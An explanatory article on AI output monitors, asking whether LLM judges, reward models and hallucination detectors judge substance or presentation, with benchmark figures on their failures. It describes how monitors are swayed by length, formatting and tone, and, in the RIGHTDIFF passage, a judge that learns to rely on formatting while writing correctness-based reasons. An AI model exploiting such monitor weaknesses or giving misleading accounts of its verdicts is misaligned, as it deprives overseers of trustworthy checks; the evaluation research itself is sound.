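# Should AI output monitors check substance or style?

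## What does an output monitor do, and how does checking style differ from checking substance?

An output monitor is a person, program or model that reads an AI system's output and decides whether to flag it. Flagging an output can withhold it from the user, send it to someone for a second look, or lower the score that a developer uses in training. A style check judges the text's wording, tone, length, formatting and how sure it sounds. A substance check compares the text's claims or reasoning with evidence, domain knowledge or a formal proof. The two checks can disagree about the same output. Large language models, which produce most of the outputs in question, write fluently on nearly any subject but are sometimes wrong, and a correct answer can also be badly written.

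### What goes in and what comes out

Every monitor receives the output it checks. Most also receive the request that the output answered, and some get a written policy, source documents or a reference answer (one supplied as correct). The monitor returns a verdict, sometimes with a score or reasons. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of models that monitor other models for misbehaviour, has the monitor answer only yes or no in one format and also quote the passage that supports a flag in the other.

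Verdicts also cover different amounts of text. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) review tests of hallucination detection. A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the available evidence. In some tests the detector judges a whole response, and in others it judges a single claim or a marked stretch of words, so scores from different settings are not directly comparable.

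Human reviewers are the oldest kind of monitor, and the most expensive. Developers have since built several automatic kinds.

A guard model is a smaller model that developers train to classify text as safe or unsafe. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) includes a typical guard model prompt, which contains a list of unsafe categories, the user's message and the model's answer. The guard model must reply "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and name any violated categories on the next. *GLiGuard* (2026), a more recent guard model, also detects refusals, sorts harms into 14 types and recognises 11 strategies for tricking a model into breaking its rules. An answer can be safe in this sense and still be false. For example, a courteous answer that gives the wrong drug dose may not fit any harm category.

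An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or flag another model's output. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common set-ups: the judge scores a single response, picks the better of two, or rates a response against a reference answer. A reward model is similar, but developers use its scores to train another model to score higher, so its mistakes shape that model's behaviour.

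Fact-checking pipelines split an output into separate claims, look up evidence for each and compare the claim with the evidence. Formal proof checkers are programs that verify every step of a proof written in a language made for computers, so style can hardly affect the result.

### The two-way test

Style means the features of an output that can change while its claims stay the same. Substance is what the output claims or argues, which can be judged for truth, support, and validity. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a study of AI-written peer reviews, distinguishes the two in its appendix with the questions "What is said?" and "How is it being said?" Its definition of style includes vocabulary, sentence length, the order of the arguments, tone, and the statistical regularities that mark one author's prose.

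This suggests a test with two halves. Reword the output without changing its claims, and a content check should give the same verdict. Change one fact and leave the wording around it alone, and the verdict should change. Here is one sentence about paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) in four versions:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Adults should take no more than 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours. | Adults should take no more than 8 g of paracetamol in 24 hours. |
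| Polished | In adults, the cumulative dose of paracetamol should not exceed 4 g in any 24-hour period. | In adults, the cumulative dose of paracetamol should not exceed 8 g in any 24-hour period. |

A content check flags the right-hand column, because 8 g a day can cause serious liver damage. A style check that passes polished prose flags the top row, so it catches one of the two false sentences and wrongly flags one of the two true ones. Flipping a coin for each sentence would give the same result on average.

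The idea is older than LLM judges. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues borrowed it from software testing in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) and applied it to programs that, for example, classify the sentiment of a tweet. In an invariance test, swapping one place name for another in a tweet about an airline should not change the sentiment score. In a directional expectation test, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the score more positive.

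A monitor needs to be tested both for steadiness under rewording and for its response to changed claims, because it can pass either test without being useful. A monitor that passes every output never changes its verdict under rewording, and one that reverses its verdict at any edit reacts to every altered fact. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a monitor's steadiness under rewording puts no limit on how well or badly it responds to changed claims. The paper then measures both in seven LLM judges, which had to decide whether a claim went further than its evidence. Three human annotators determined which edits made a claim go further.

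With judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. Reformatting flipped 2.9% of verdicts, extending a claim to a new domain flipped 44.5%, and deleting a hedge flipped 21.0%. The edits that should have mattered were subtle and made a claim only somewhat broader or firmer, so the 31.9% is probably a poor guide to how often judges miss a plain factual error like the 8 g above.

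*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing tool from the RAND Corporation, includes a cruder version of the second half. It rewrites a response to clearly break the grading rules while keeping the same topic and overall structure, then checks that the judge's decision flips. None of the four judges tested was reliable across all four benchmarks, and on two of the benchmarks the judges did worst when only the layout changed. This seems at odds with the 2.9% that Chen and colleagues found for reformatting, though Dev and colleagues sampled only ten responses from each of those two benchmarks.

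The test needs a stated criterion. *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, 2026) points out that formatting may be irrelevant when judging faithfulness but directly relevant when judging professionalism. The criterion here is whether the claims are correct and the reasoning is sound.

It also needs edits that leave the claims unchanged, and those are hard to write. An assured tone is style, but "the drug may reduce pain" and "the drug reduces pain" are different claims, and a monitor with evidence for only the weaker one ought to treat them differently. Padding can also affect how readers interpret a claim. Chen and colleagues had a model lengthen sentences with supposedly empty phrases such as "as is well known", and annotators often read the result as claiming more than the original. Chen and colleagues eventually dropped both of their edits that added length, because the annotators could not agree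 on whether the claim had changed. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) reports better results from rewriting research ideas in different styles. Human annotators checked 320 pairs and found that 93.1% kept the scientific substance. A changed verdict might still be justified for the rest, about one pair in fourteen.

### What a content check can rest on

A content check needs something to compare the output with, and there are four candidates.

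A monitor can check substance against documents supplied with the output, such as a patient's record or the article being summarised, against evidence it retrieves from a database or the web, or against its own knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training or a human reviewer's expertise. Belikova and Rykov note that these standards can conflict. A statement is *faithful* if the supplied or retrieved text supports it and *factual* if it agrees with what is known about the world. A summary can add a true detail that its source never mentions, or faithfully repeat the source's mistake. A claim can also be undetermined, meaning that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts it, and somebody has to decide in advance whether the monitor should flag such claims.

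The fourth candidate is a mechanical check, such as running the code, redoing the sum or calling a solver. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) is about systems in which a solver (a program that settles logical questions) reaches a verified verdict and a language model then reports it in prose. Sometimes the model reports the opposite verdict. A monitor that compares the model's conclusion with the solver's verdict catches every such reversal and raises no false alarms, provided it reads both correctly. A monitor that only checks the answer for internal consistency misses the cases where the model misquotes the verdict and then draws a conclusion that fits the misquotation. Such an answer looks exactly like a correct report of the opposite verdict, so the error can't be detected without the solver's result.

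Mechanical checks are reliable for what they cover, but they may not cover much. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested ways of spotting faulty references in scientific papers. A program that only looked up each reference's DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, wrongly flagged 4% of the valid references but caught only 22% of the faulty ones. This kind of lookup can miss a made-up reference that has a real DOI or no DOI at all.

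In practice, many monitors mix style and substance. The judge prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) asks the model to consider helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, then return a single score from 0 to 100. A response that scores 70 might be accurate but clumsy, or elegant but wrong. Telling a model to focus on substance doesn't guarantee that it will. In *CoCoNUTS*, the prompts directed models to use content to judge whether a human or an AI had supplied the ideas in a peer review. The two models whose reasoning could be inspected still often relied on polished transitions and formulaic phrases. A monitor's label or prompt is therefore weak evidence of which kind of check it performs. The two-way test is one way to find out what drives its verdicts.

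### Scoring a monitor

*Recall* is the share of defective outputs that a monitor flags. *Specificity* is the share of sound outputs that it leaves alone. Some authors report the complements, the miss rate (one minus recall) and the false alarm or false positive rate (one minus specificity). *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of recall and specificity:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{recall} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

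Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on average. Plain accuracy is misleading when defects are rare. If 2% of outputs are false, a monitor that never flags anything is 98% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

These measures all assume a fixed cut-off between flagging and passing. Many monitors return a score instead, and lowering the cut-off raises recall but reduces specificity. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all cut-offs. It is the probability that the monitor scores a random defective output as more suspect than a random sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is again no better than chance.

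None of these numbers gives the chance that a particular flag is right, because that also depends on how common defects are. Take 1,000 outputs, 20 of them false, and a monitor with a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. It flags 16 of the 20 false outputs. It also flags 10% of the 980 sound ones, which is 98. Of its 114 flags, 16 are right, or 14%. In general, with recall $r$, specificity $s$ and a share $\pi$ of defective outputs,

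$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi)}.$$

In this example, raising recall to 100% lifts the share to only 17%, while raising specificity to 99% lifts it to about 62%. When defects are rare, nearly all the improvement comes from flagging fewer sound outputs.

Real monitors have this problem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a higher base rate, with malicious requests making up roughly 8% of what users send to language models, and in its worked example only 44% of flagged requests are malicious. The problem is worse for the references that Kim and colleagues studied. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model since superseded, caught 84% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 41% of the valid ones. More than half the references in that benchmark are faulty, so about 70% of the model's flags were right. If only 2% of the references were faulty, 4% of its flags would be right.

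### More text than people can review

This arithmetic mattered less when people could read most of what models wrote. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose management had called for doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

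Other organisations are also using AI to check AI, but with less record-keeping. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm GWI in which 56% of UK business leaders had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Some of them now use one AI to check another. The software company, at least, had no sudden drop in quality, as the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. But He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects, and that researchers are only beginning to evaluate the automated reviewers that replaced people.

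## Do false outputs read differently from true ones?

Many detectors that never check the facts have scored well at telling false text from true, but much of that success comes from quirks in how researchers built the tests. Without the quirks, most of these detectors do little better than chance. Psychologists have given reasons to expect human lies to read differently from true statements. A style check that worked would be very convenient, because a monitor could do without documents, experts or a search engine, and could judge claims that nobody has looked into yet.

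### Why lies might leave traces

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, review psychological theories of how lying affects language. On one theory, inventing a story takes more mental effort than recalling a real one, so liars should tend to use simple sentences and avoid words like "but" and "except", which draw distinctions they then have to remember. On another, liars distance themselves from the lie by using "I" and "my" less often. Memories of real events also tend to contain more sights, sounds, times and places than invented stories do, and liars have a reason to leave out details that others could check.

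Software can count all of these things. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, has a good record of identifying authors. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) traces it back to 1963, when Mosteller and Wallace used word counts to work out who had written some historical documents. Researchers later used similar methods to identify programmers from their code and cybercriminals from their forum posts. Others used them to detect fake reviews and fake news, with promising results, although a writer who knows which features a detector measures can imitate someone else's style.

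The psychological theories don't carry over easily to language models. Most false outputs are mistakes rather than lies, and a model does about as much computation for each word of a false sentence as for each word of a true one. Errors could still affect the wording, though. For example, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge might hedge more or choose less common words.

### True and false text from the same model

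In 2019 researchers worried that people would use language models to mass-produce fake news. Detectors that recognised machine-written text looked like a good defence, at least while few honest writers used such models. Schuster and colleagues asked what would happen once honest writers used them too.

They used Grover, a news-writing language model with its own detector. For one dataset, Grover generated one-sentence answers to questions about CNN articles. Human annotators labelled each answer true or false, and the team discarded the 29% that made no sense. The detector then had to separate false answers from true ones written by the same model. This simulates an honest user who keeps only the model's correct suggestions and a dishonest user who keeps only the false ones.

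For the other dataset, the team took *New York Times* articles, deleted a few instances of "not" or "no", and inserted the same number elsewhere, at points where another model, GPT-2, rated a negation as likely. They left the rest of the journalist's text unchanged.

The team trained the detector on examples from each dataset before testing it. They also trained it to tell human text from machine text, for comparison:

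| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True and false answers, all written by Grover | 71% |
| Original articles and copies with 2 changed negations | 53% |
| Original articles and copies with 10 changed negations | 65% |
| Human answers and Grover answers | 83% |
| Human articles and articles with one sentence added by GPT-2 | 95% |

The detector's 71% accuracy is well above the 51% it would get by always guessing the more common label, but it probably overstates how much style reveals about whether an answer is false. The annotators called an answer false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer, and a classifier given only the length was 56% accurate. On false answers of ten words or fewer, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

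A volunteer working from the text alone did no better than the detector, with an F1 score of 0.68 on about 100 answers against the detector's 0.71. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flags that are right.) Another volunteer, who could look things up, got 0.84. With one person in each condition the exact figures mean little, but the gap is large, as one would expect if the text alone didn't show whether an answer was true. On the articles with two changed negations, people beat the detector, with an F1 of 0.74, though the negations were highlighted for them. They still missed 41% of the altered articles. Some of those misses were due to flaws in the dataset. When the team reviewed the articles that people had misjudged, the added negation had changed the meaning in only 60% of them.

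Authorship is much easier to detect than truth because a model's habits of word choice affect everything it writes, so every sentence carries some evidence of who wrote it. Truth depends on how a sentence relates to the world. For a question about where the police had stopped a suspect, Grover generated the answer "2 blocks from the U.S. Capitol." That answer would read the same if the police had stopped the suspect in Baltimore. Authorship can indicate truth only as long as honest and dishonest writers use different tools, and they no longer do. Detecting authorship doesn't help an output monitor, because a model wrote everything the monitor checks.

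Grover and GPT-2 are very weak by today's standards, and this result comes from a single detector. Better models might be more consistent in style, or they might have subtler patterns that a better detector could pick up. Later tests with newer models, described below, suggest that style hasn't become more informative.

### Do people write differently when they lie?

Schuster and colleagues argued that people change their style when they deceive but language models don't, so machine-written falsehoods might be harder to catch than human ones. Velutharambath and colleagues dispute that people's style changes when they deceive.

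They began by separating deception from falsehood. They defined a text as deceptive if its author argues for a claim without believing it, whether or not the claim is true. Someone who sincerely argues that the Earth is flat is therefore not deceptive, but someone who believes that camels store water in their humps and argues that the humps contain fat is deceptive, even though the claim is correct. Earlier studies often mixed up deception and falsehood, so a detector could do well by spotting implausible claims.

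The team then collected about 2,800 short persuasive texts in German and English. In the first German collection, people argued for a statement they were given and then reported whether they believed it. The weakness of this method is that arguing for a statement may lead people to believe it. In the later collections, participants first chose a statement they strongly believed, confirmed the choice and explained their reasons. Each then wrote one text for the statement and one for its opposite. To encourage effort, the team promised a bonus for convincing arguments and told participants that the texts would appear in a public forum.

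The cues that the team tested came from the deception literature and fall into eight groups:

- how much people write
- how complex their sentences are
- how varied their vocabulary is
- how specific they are, for example in details of time and place
- how much positive or negative emotion they express
- how uncertain they sound
- how many intensifying words they use, such as "very"
- how far they distance themselves from what they say, for example by avoiding "I"

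Software turned these into dozens of measurements, and the team correlated each with whether the text was deceptive. After correction for the number of tests, none of the correlations was statistically significant in any of the three collections. The team also ran the analysis on four older English datasets. Some cues were significant there, but correlations across all the datasets ranged from about −0.2 to 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. Some cues were also linked to honesty in one dataset and deception in another. A measure of how "authentic" a text sounds was associated with honesty in two datasets of opinions, but with deception in one of everyday statements and one of personal plans. Varied vocabulary, supposedly a mark of honesty, was associated with deception in three of the four.

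Trained classifiers followed the same pattern. On one of the older opinion datasets, a fine-tuned language model reached an F1 of almost 0.8, even on topics absent from its training data. On the new collections, everything the team tried scored close to chance, including large language models such as GPT-4o, which the team had told to judge the author's intent rather than the accuracy of the claims. With a simple prompt, the large language models called most texts honest. One of them, Mistral-7B, often cited an honest tone, emotional expression, coherence or factual accuracy as its reason for calling a deceptive text honest. It accepted a text claiming that camels store water in their humps, and described this as correcting a misconception.

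These models are old, and a newer one would presumably get the facts about camels right. That wouldn't make it better at detecting deception as the study defines it, because those facts don't show what the author believes. The lack of correlations also doesn't depend on any language model.

The 2019 premise was probably wrong for this kind of writing. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that a person who sets out to persuade uses the same techniques whether or not they believe the case, much as a debater does. But their participants had little to lose. The researchers say that lies told in court or under emotional pressure may leave clearer traces, and that other measurements might find cues that theirs missed. Either way, the 2019 paper's practical conclusion still holds, because if style is a poor guide even to human lies, there is less reason to expect it to reveal a machine's mistakes.

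### Clues in the wording of test claims

FEVER, a widely used collection of claims for testing fact-checking software, had a problem similar to that of the older deception datasets, which were easier than the real task. Fifty annotators produced its 185,445 claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). They wrote simple claims based on sentences from Wikipedia, then altered the claims, for example by swapping one person for another or adding a negation. Annotators then checked each claim against Wikipedia and labelled it as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. A fact-checking program is supposed to find the relevant evidence and reach the same verdict.

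In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model by current standards, to predict a claim's label from the claim alone. The three labels are equally common in the test data, so guessing gets 33.3%. BERT got 61.7%, only about 8 points below a leading system that also saw the evidence.

Most of this came from how annotators made claims false. The easiest way to turn a true sentence into a false one is to put "not" in it. Thorne and colleagues had noticed during trials that most annotators struggled to think of anything subtler, so they added examples and made the annotation software highlight the word "not" to discourage its use. But in the training data, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" were in refuted claims, and the figures for "refused to" and "failed to" were even higher. The development data, which the researchers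 used for testing, had the same pattern.

Negation is part of a claim's meaning, so it isn't purely stylistic. But the classifier had no evidence to compare the claim with, so it could use "did not" only as a mannerism of the people who wrote the false claims. Outside knowledge of some of the facts could also explain the classifier's advantage. To test this, the researchers trained a different classifier twice, once with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones, which carried no such knowledge. The first version scored 57.3% and the second 54.1%, so outside knowledge accounted for only a small part of the advantage.

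*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that evidence still helped a newer model, which scored 61.5% with the claim alone and 88.9% with the evidence as well. But a high score doesn't show how much a system relied on the claim and how much on the evidence.

Schuster and colleagues therefore built a test in which a claim's wording doesn't help predict whether it is true. For example, they started with the claim "Aristotle spent time in Athens" and a passage saying that he joined Plato's Academy there. They added the claim "Aristotle did not visit Athens" and an invented passage saying that he never went. They then paired each claim with each passage, making four cases. One passage supports each claim and the other refutes it, so the words "did not" no longer help predict the answer. The accuracy of a version of BERT trained to use evidence fell from 86.2%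 on the original supported and refuted claims to 58.3% on the new ones, where guessing gets 50%. Some of that drop might have come from invented passages that contradict what BERT had learned about the world, but a system with much less background knowledge did no better.

Two later datasets tried to prevent the problem from the start:

| Dataset | Accuracy from the claim alone | Always guessing the commonest label |
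|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2018) | 61.7% | 33.3% |
| FEVEROUS (2021) | 58% | 56% |
| VitaminC (2021) | 50% | 50% |

*FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) used longer claims, many of which need evidence from tables as well as text. Annotators left to themselves preferred to write true claims, so the team told them whether to make the first claim in each set of three true or false, and kept the two in balance. Throughout the annotation, the researchers also measured how strongly individual words were associated with each verdict and found no strong link. A classifier that saw only the claims beat the simplest guess by two points, compared with 28 for FEVER.

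Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) use a method closer to the Aristotle example in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. They collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact, such as an updated sales figure. Where possible, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supported and the new one refuted, and another that the new sentence supported and the old one refuted. Almost every claim therefore appears with two nearly identical pieces of evidence that require different verdicts.

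This also tests whether a fact-checker responds to its evidence. A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of the cases where the evidence had switched between supporting and refuting the claim. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised that to 86%. So the mannerisms in FEVER had inflated test scores and also led systems trained on it to rely too little on the evidence they were given.

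### Twenty-two hallucination detectors

FEVER's claims came from people. Newer tests use text from language models, and some of them have a more basic flaw.

Hallucination detectors often work without looking anything up. Some use only text. SelfCheckGPT, for instance, has the model answer the same question ten more times and looks for contradictions. Others use the probabilities that the model gave to its words, on the theory that these are lower when the model is making something up. A third kind reads the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. Hidden states contain much more than style, so they are a good place to look for traces of errors, if errors leave any.

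*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 such methods on six datasets, using 12 open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. But it ran all 22 methods on only one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and tested each of the other 11 with a handful of methods on two datasets.

The flaw that they investigated is that four of the datasets put a correct answer and a hallucinated one into the same prompt. A detector can then score well by comparing the two texts, without learning anything about hallucination. To measure how far this could go, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that compares words and does nothing else:

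$$s = \cos\big(\text{tfidf}(r_{\text{hal}}),\ \text{tfidf}(r_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Here $r_{\text{hal}}$ is the hallucinated answer and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference answer. The function tfidf turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. A word gets a high number if it is frequent in that text but rare in the rest of the collection, so "the" gets a low number and "paracetamol" a high one. The cosine measures how closely two such lists match. It is 1 if both texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common.

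This control uses no information about the world or the model's internal workings. If a detector scores about the same as the control on a dataset, word overlap may explain its success there. The authors flag any detector whose AUROC (where 0.5 is chance) comes within 0.05 of the control's.

On HaluEval, a popular set of general-knowledge questions, the control reached an AUROC of 0.98. Here is how it compares with three of the detectors on all six datasets:

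| Dataset | Both answers in the prompt? | Text control | DRIFT | SAPLMA | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| MedHallu | Yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Legal | Yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RAGTruth | No | – | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| HaluBench | No | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The control's 0.98 shows that a near-perfect score on HaluEval needs no understanding of hallucination. For example, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own detector, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when they ran it again on answers the model had produced without the correct answer in the prompt. The 0.98 isn't evidence that hallucinations have a recognisable style, because the control has the reference answer, which a monitor in ordinary use would not.

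Most of the other methods didn't benefit from the shortcut. Many also scored near 0.5 on HaluEval, so they failed even on an easy test.

RAGTruth is closer to real use. Its answers come from models that worked from supplied passages, and human experts then marked the hallucinations. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, and that none was significantly better than chance. But their results table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39, and they don't explain either score. The method at 0.78 measures how much the model's hidden states vary when it answers the same question ten times. Its score might be a real success or an error in the table.

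The model's own word probabilities didn't help distinguish hallucinated answers from sound ones either. Average probabilities were nearly identical for both, and a detector using them scored about 0.5 on RAGTruth. Word probabilities capture much of what makes text read naturally, and by that measure the hallucinated answers read as naturally as the sound ones.

RAGTruth's labelled answers are older than Llama 3.3, so the detectors probably used the hidden states of a model processing another model's answers. A model's hidden states might reveal more about its own mistakes.

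### The exception, and how far it extends

Results were much better on HaluBench, where DRIFT and SAPLMA, a simpler method from 2023, both reached an AUROC of about 0.91. Both are supervised probes, small classifiers that learn from labelled examples which patterns in the hidden states go with hallucination. SAPLMA uses a single layer, and DRIFT uses the differences between several. The result held across the 12 models, with each method averaging 0.88. Probes are also fast. SAPLMA adds about a tenth of a second per answer once the hidden states are available, while SelfCheckGPT requires the model to generate ten more answers.

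This is the best evidence in *PARALLAX* that errors leave a usable trace, but the labels in HaluBench came from an automated LLM judge, so the probes may partly have learned to predict the judge's labels. The text control also scored 0.77 on this dataset, so the wording differed between sound and hallucinated answers. (A diagram in the same paper puts the control at about 0.5 here, so one of the two figures must be wrong.) The probes' 0.14 margin over the control is a safer estimate of what the hidden states added. Probes also need access to the model's internals, so they can't monitor a commercial model from outside.

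A bigger problem is that a probe may work only on the kind of data it was trained on. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on each dataset in turn and tested it on the others. A probe trained on HaluBench scored 0.80 on HaluBench but only 0.52 on RAGTruth. One trained on the medical questions in MedHallu scored 0.33 on HaluBench, so it tended to rate sound answers as more suspect than hallucinated ones. The best transfer was from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.73.

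Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) had already found the same weakness, and one reason for it, in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They asked why some detectors had good reported scores on RAGTruth. One of these was ReDeEP, which tracks how much a model relies on the supplied passages and how much on its own memory.

RAGTruth contains three kinds of task: answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. The last is much harder for the models. With Llama 2 7B, 86% of the outputs from structured data contained a hallucination, against 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. The researchers wrote a rule that flags every output from structured data and passes everything else, without using the output's text. Its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 to 0.75 for the two versions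 of ReDeEP.

The rule works because AUROC compares random pairs of outputs, one hallucinated and one sound. When all three tasks are pooled, the hallucinated output is likely to come from the structured-data task and the sound one from another task, so a detector can rank many pairs correctly by recognising the task. This is easy because only the structured data came as JSON, and a simple probe of the hidden states could detect JSON in a prompt without error. Recognising the task doesn't help when all the outputs come from the same task. In those tests, ReDeEP scored 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on prose from structured data, all lower than its overall score of 0.73.

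This may also explain why SAPLMA scored 0.70 on RAGTruth in one study and 0.46 in the other. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their RAGTruth sample as news and question answering, so it may have left out the structured data that contains the shortcut.

Dubanowska and colleagues then tested detectors trained on RAGTruth on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. All five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55 overall. Dubanowska and colleagues also cite earlier work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who found that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they added negations to the test sentences. This resembles the FEVER result, although SAPLMA uses a model's internals rather than its words.

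They advise training or tuning a detector on one dataset and testing it on another, and comparing it with crude rules like the one about structured data. Anyone choosing a monitor could run the same test on a sample of their own outputs, labelled by people who have checked the facts. A published score is a poor substitute for that test. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including mathematics, code and tool use. A detector's performance depended heavily on the task and on which model had written the output. Access to hidden states raised the best scores but did not reliably improve results across settings.

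## Does presentation sway monitors that are told to judge content?

LLM judges and reward models often favour the better-presented answer, even when their task is to pick the correct one. In 2024 a leading reward model picked the right answer less than half the time when the wrong one was longer or better formatted. One reward model is now right in over 90% of such cases, but many others still score below chance.

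### How style gets into a verdict

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the score that the reward model gives an answer, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The loss falls whenever the preferred answer's score rises relative to the other's, whatever the reason. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier research finding that the longer answer is preferred 56–63% of the time in open datasets of such pairs. Length therefore helps predict the label, and it is much easier to measure than truth. Reward models that learn from this data turn a mild imbalance into a strong link between length and reward.

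An LLM judge also gets instructions, but listing accuracy among the criteria in its prompt doesn't determine how much weight accuracy gets. Extra training can make this problem worse. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *RIGHTDIFF* that a judge rewarded only for reaching the right verdict can learn to rely on length or formatting and then write plausible criteria to justify its choice, so its stated reasons may be entirely about correctness even when formatting determined the verdict.

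The two-way test varies style and content separately. Researchers also use a third comparison, in which the wrong answer has the better presentation. This comparison matters most for a monitor, because a judge's bias toward headings does little harm if it only affects the choice between two correct answers.

### Sarcasm cost more than errors

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test in which a judge compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. They asked the judge for an overall preference and separate preferences on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then measured how closely the tested models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores. Averaged over four judges, the correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for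 conciseness.

The 0.999 correlation between style ratings and overall scores is weaker evidence that style swayed the judge than it seems. The judge gave all its ratings together, so its overall impression may have shaped the style rating rather than the reverse. Strong models also tend to do well on several criteria, which is presumably why correctness tracked the overall score too.

Their other experiment is more informative because it changed one thing at a time. The researchers altered every answer from the top-scoring model. To make an answer wrong, they changed one important fact by hand, for example from "always" to "never". To change the style, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers and told it to leave the factual claims alone.

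| Change made to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge here was also GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may not have known some of the facts. It was giving a general preference, which can reasonably include tone. But correctness was among its criteria, and a monitor with these priorities would be much more likely to pass a polite answer with a serious mistake than a rude but correct one.

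### Right answers against better-presented wrong ones

Earlier tests of reward models often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) largely prevented this by using GPT-4o to write both answers for chat, mathematics and code. For chat, the researchers had it insert factual errors, which human annotators checked. For mathematics and code, they sampled several attempts and kept one correct and one incorrect, using known answers and software tests to tell them apart. In the fourth category, safety, the better response is sometimes a refusal.

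Every answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. Pairing each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three splits:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
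| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In one of their examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment about quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Padding the wrong version with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the score by 0.19, to 4.66.

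Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best of the nearly 40 reward models tested, scored 46.6% on the hard split, where guessing gets 50%. *AdaJudge* (Miao, Liang and Du, 2026) lists its scores as 89.0% on the easy split and 74.7% on the normal one. The underlying right and wrong answers are the same in all three splits, so the 42-point drop from easy to hard comes from how they are presented.

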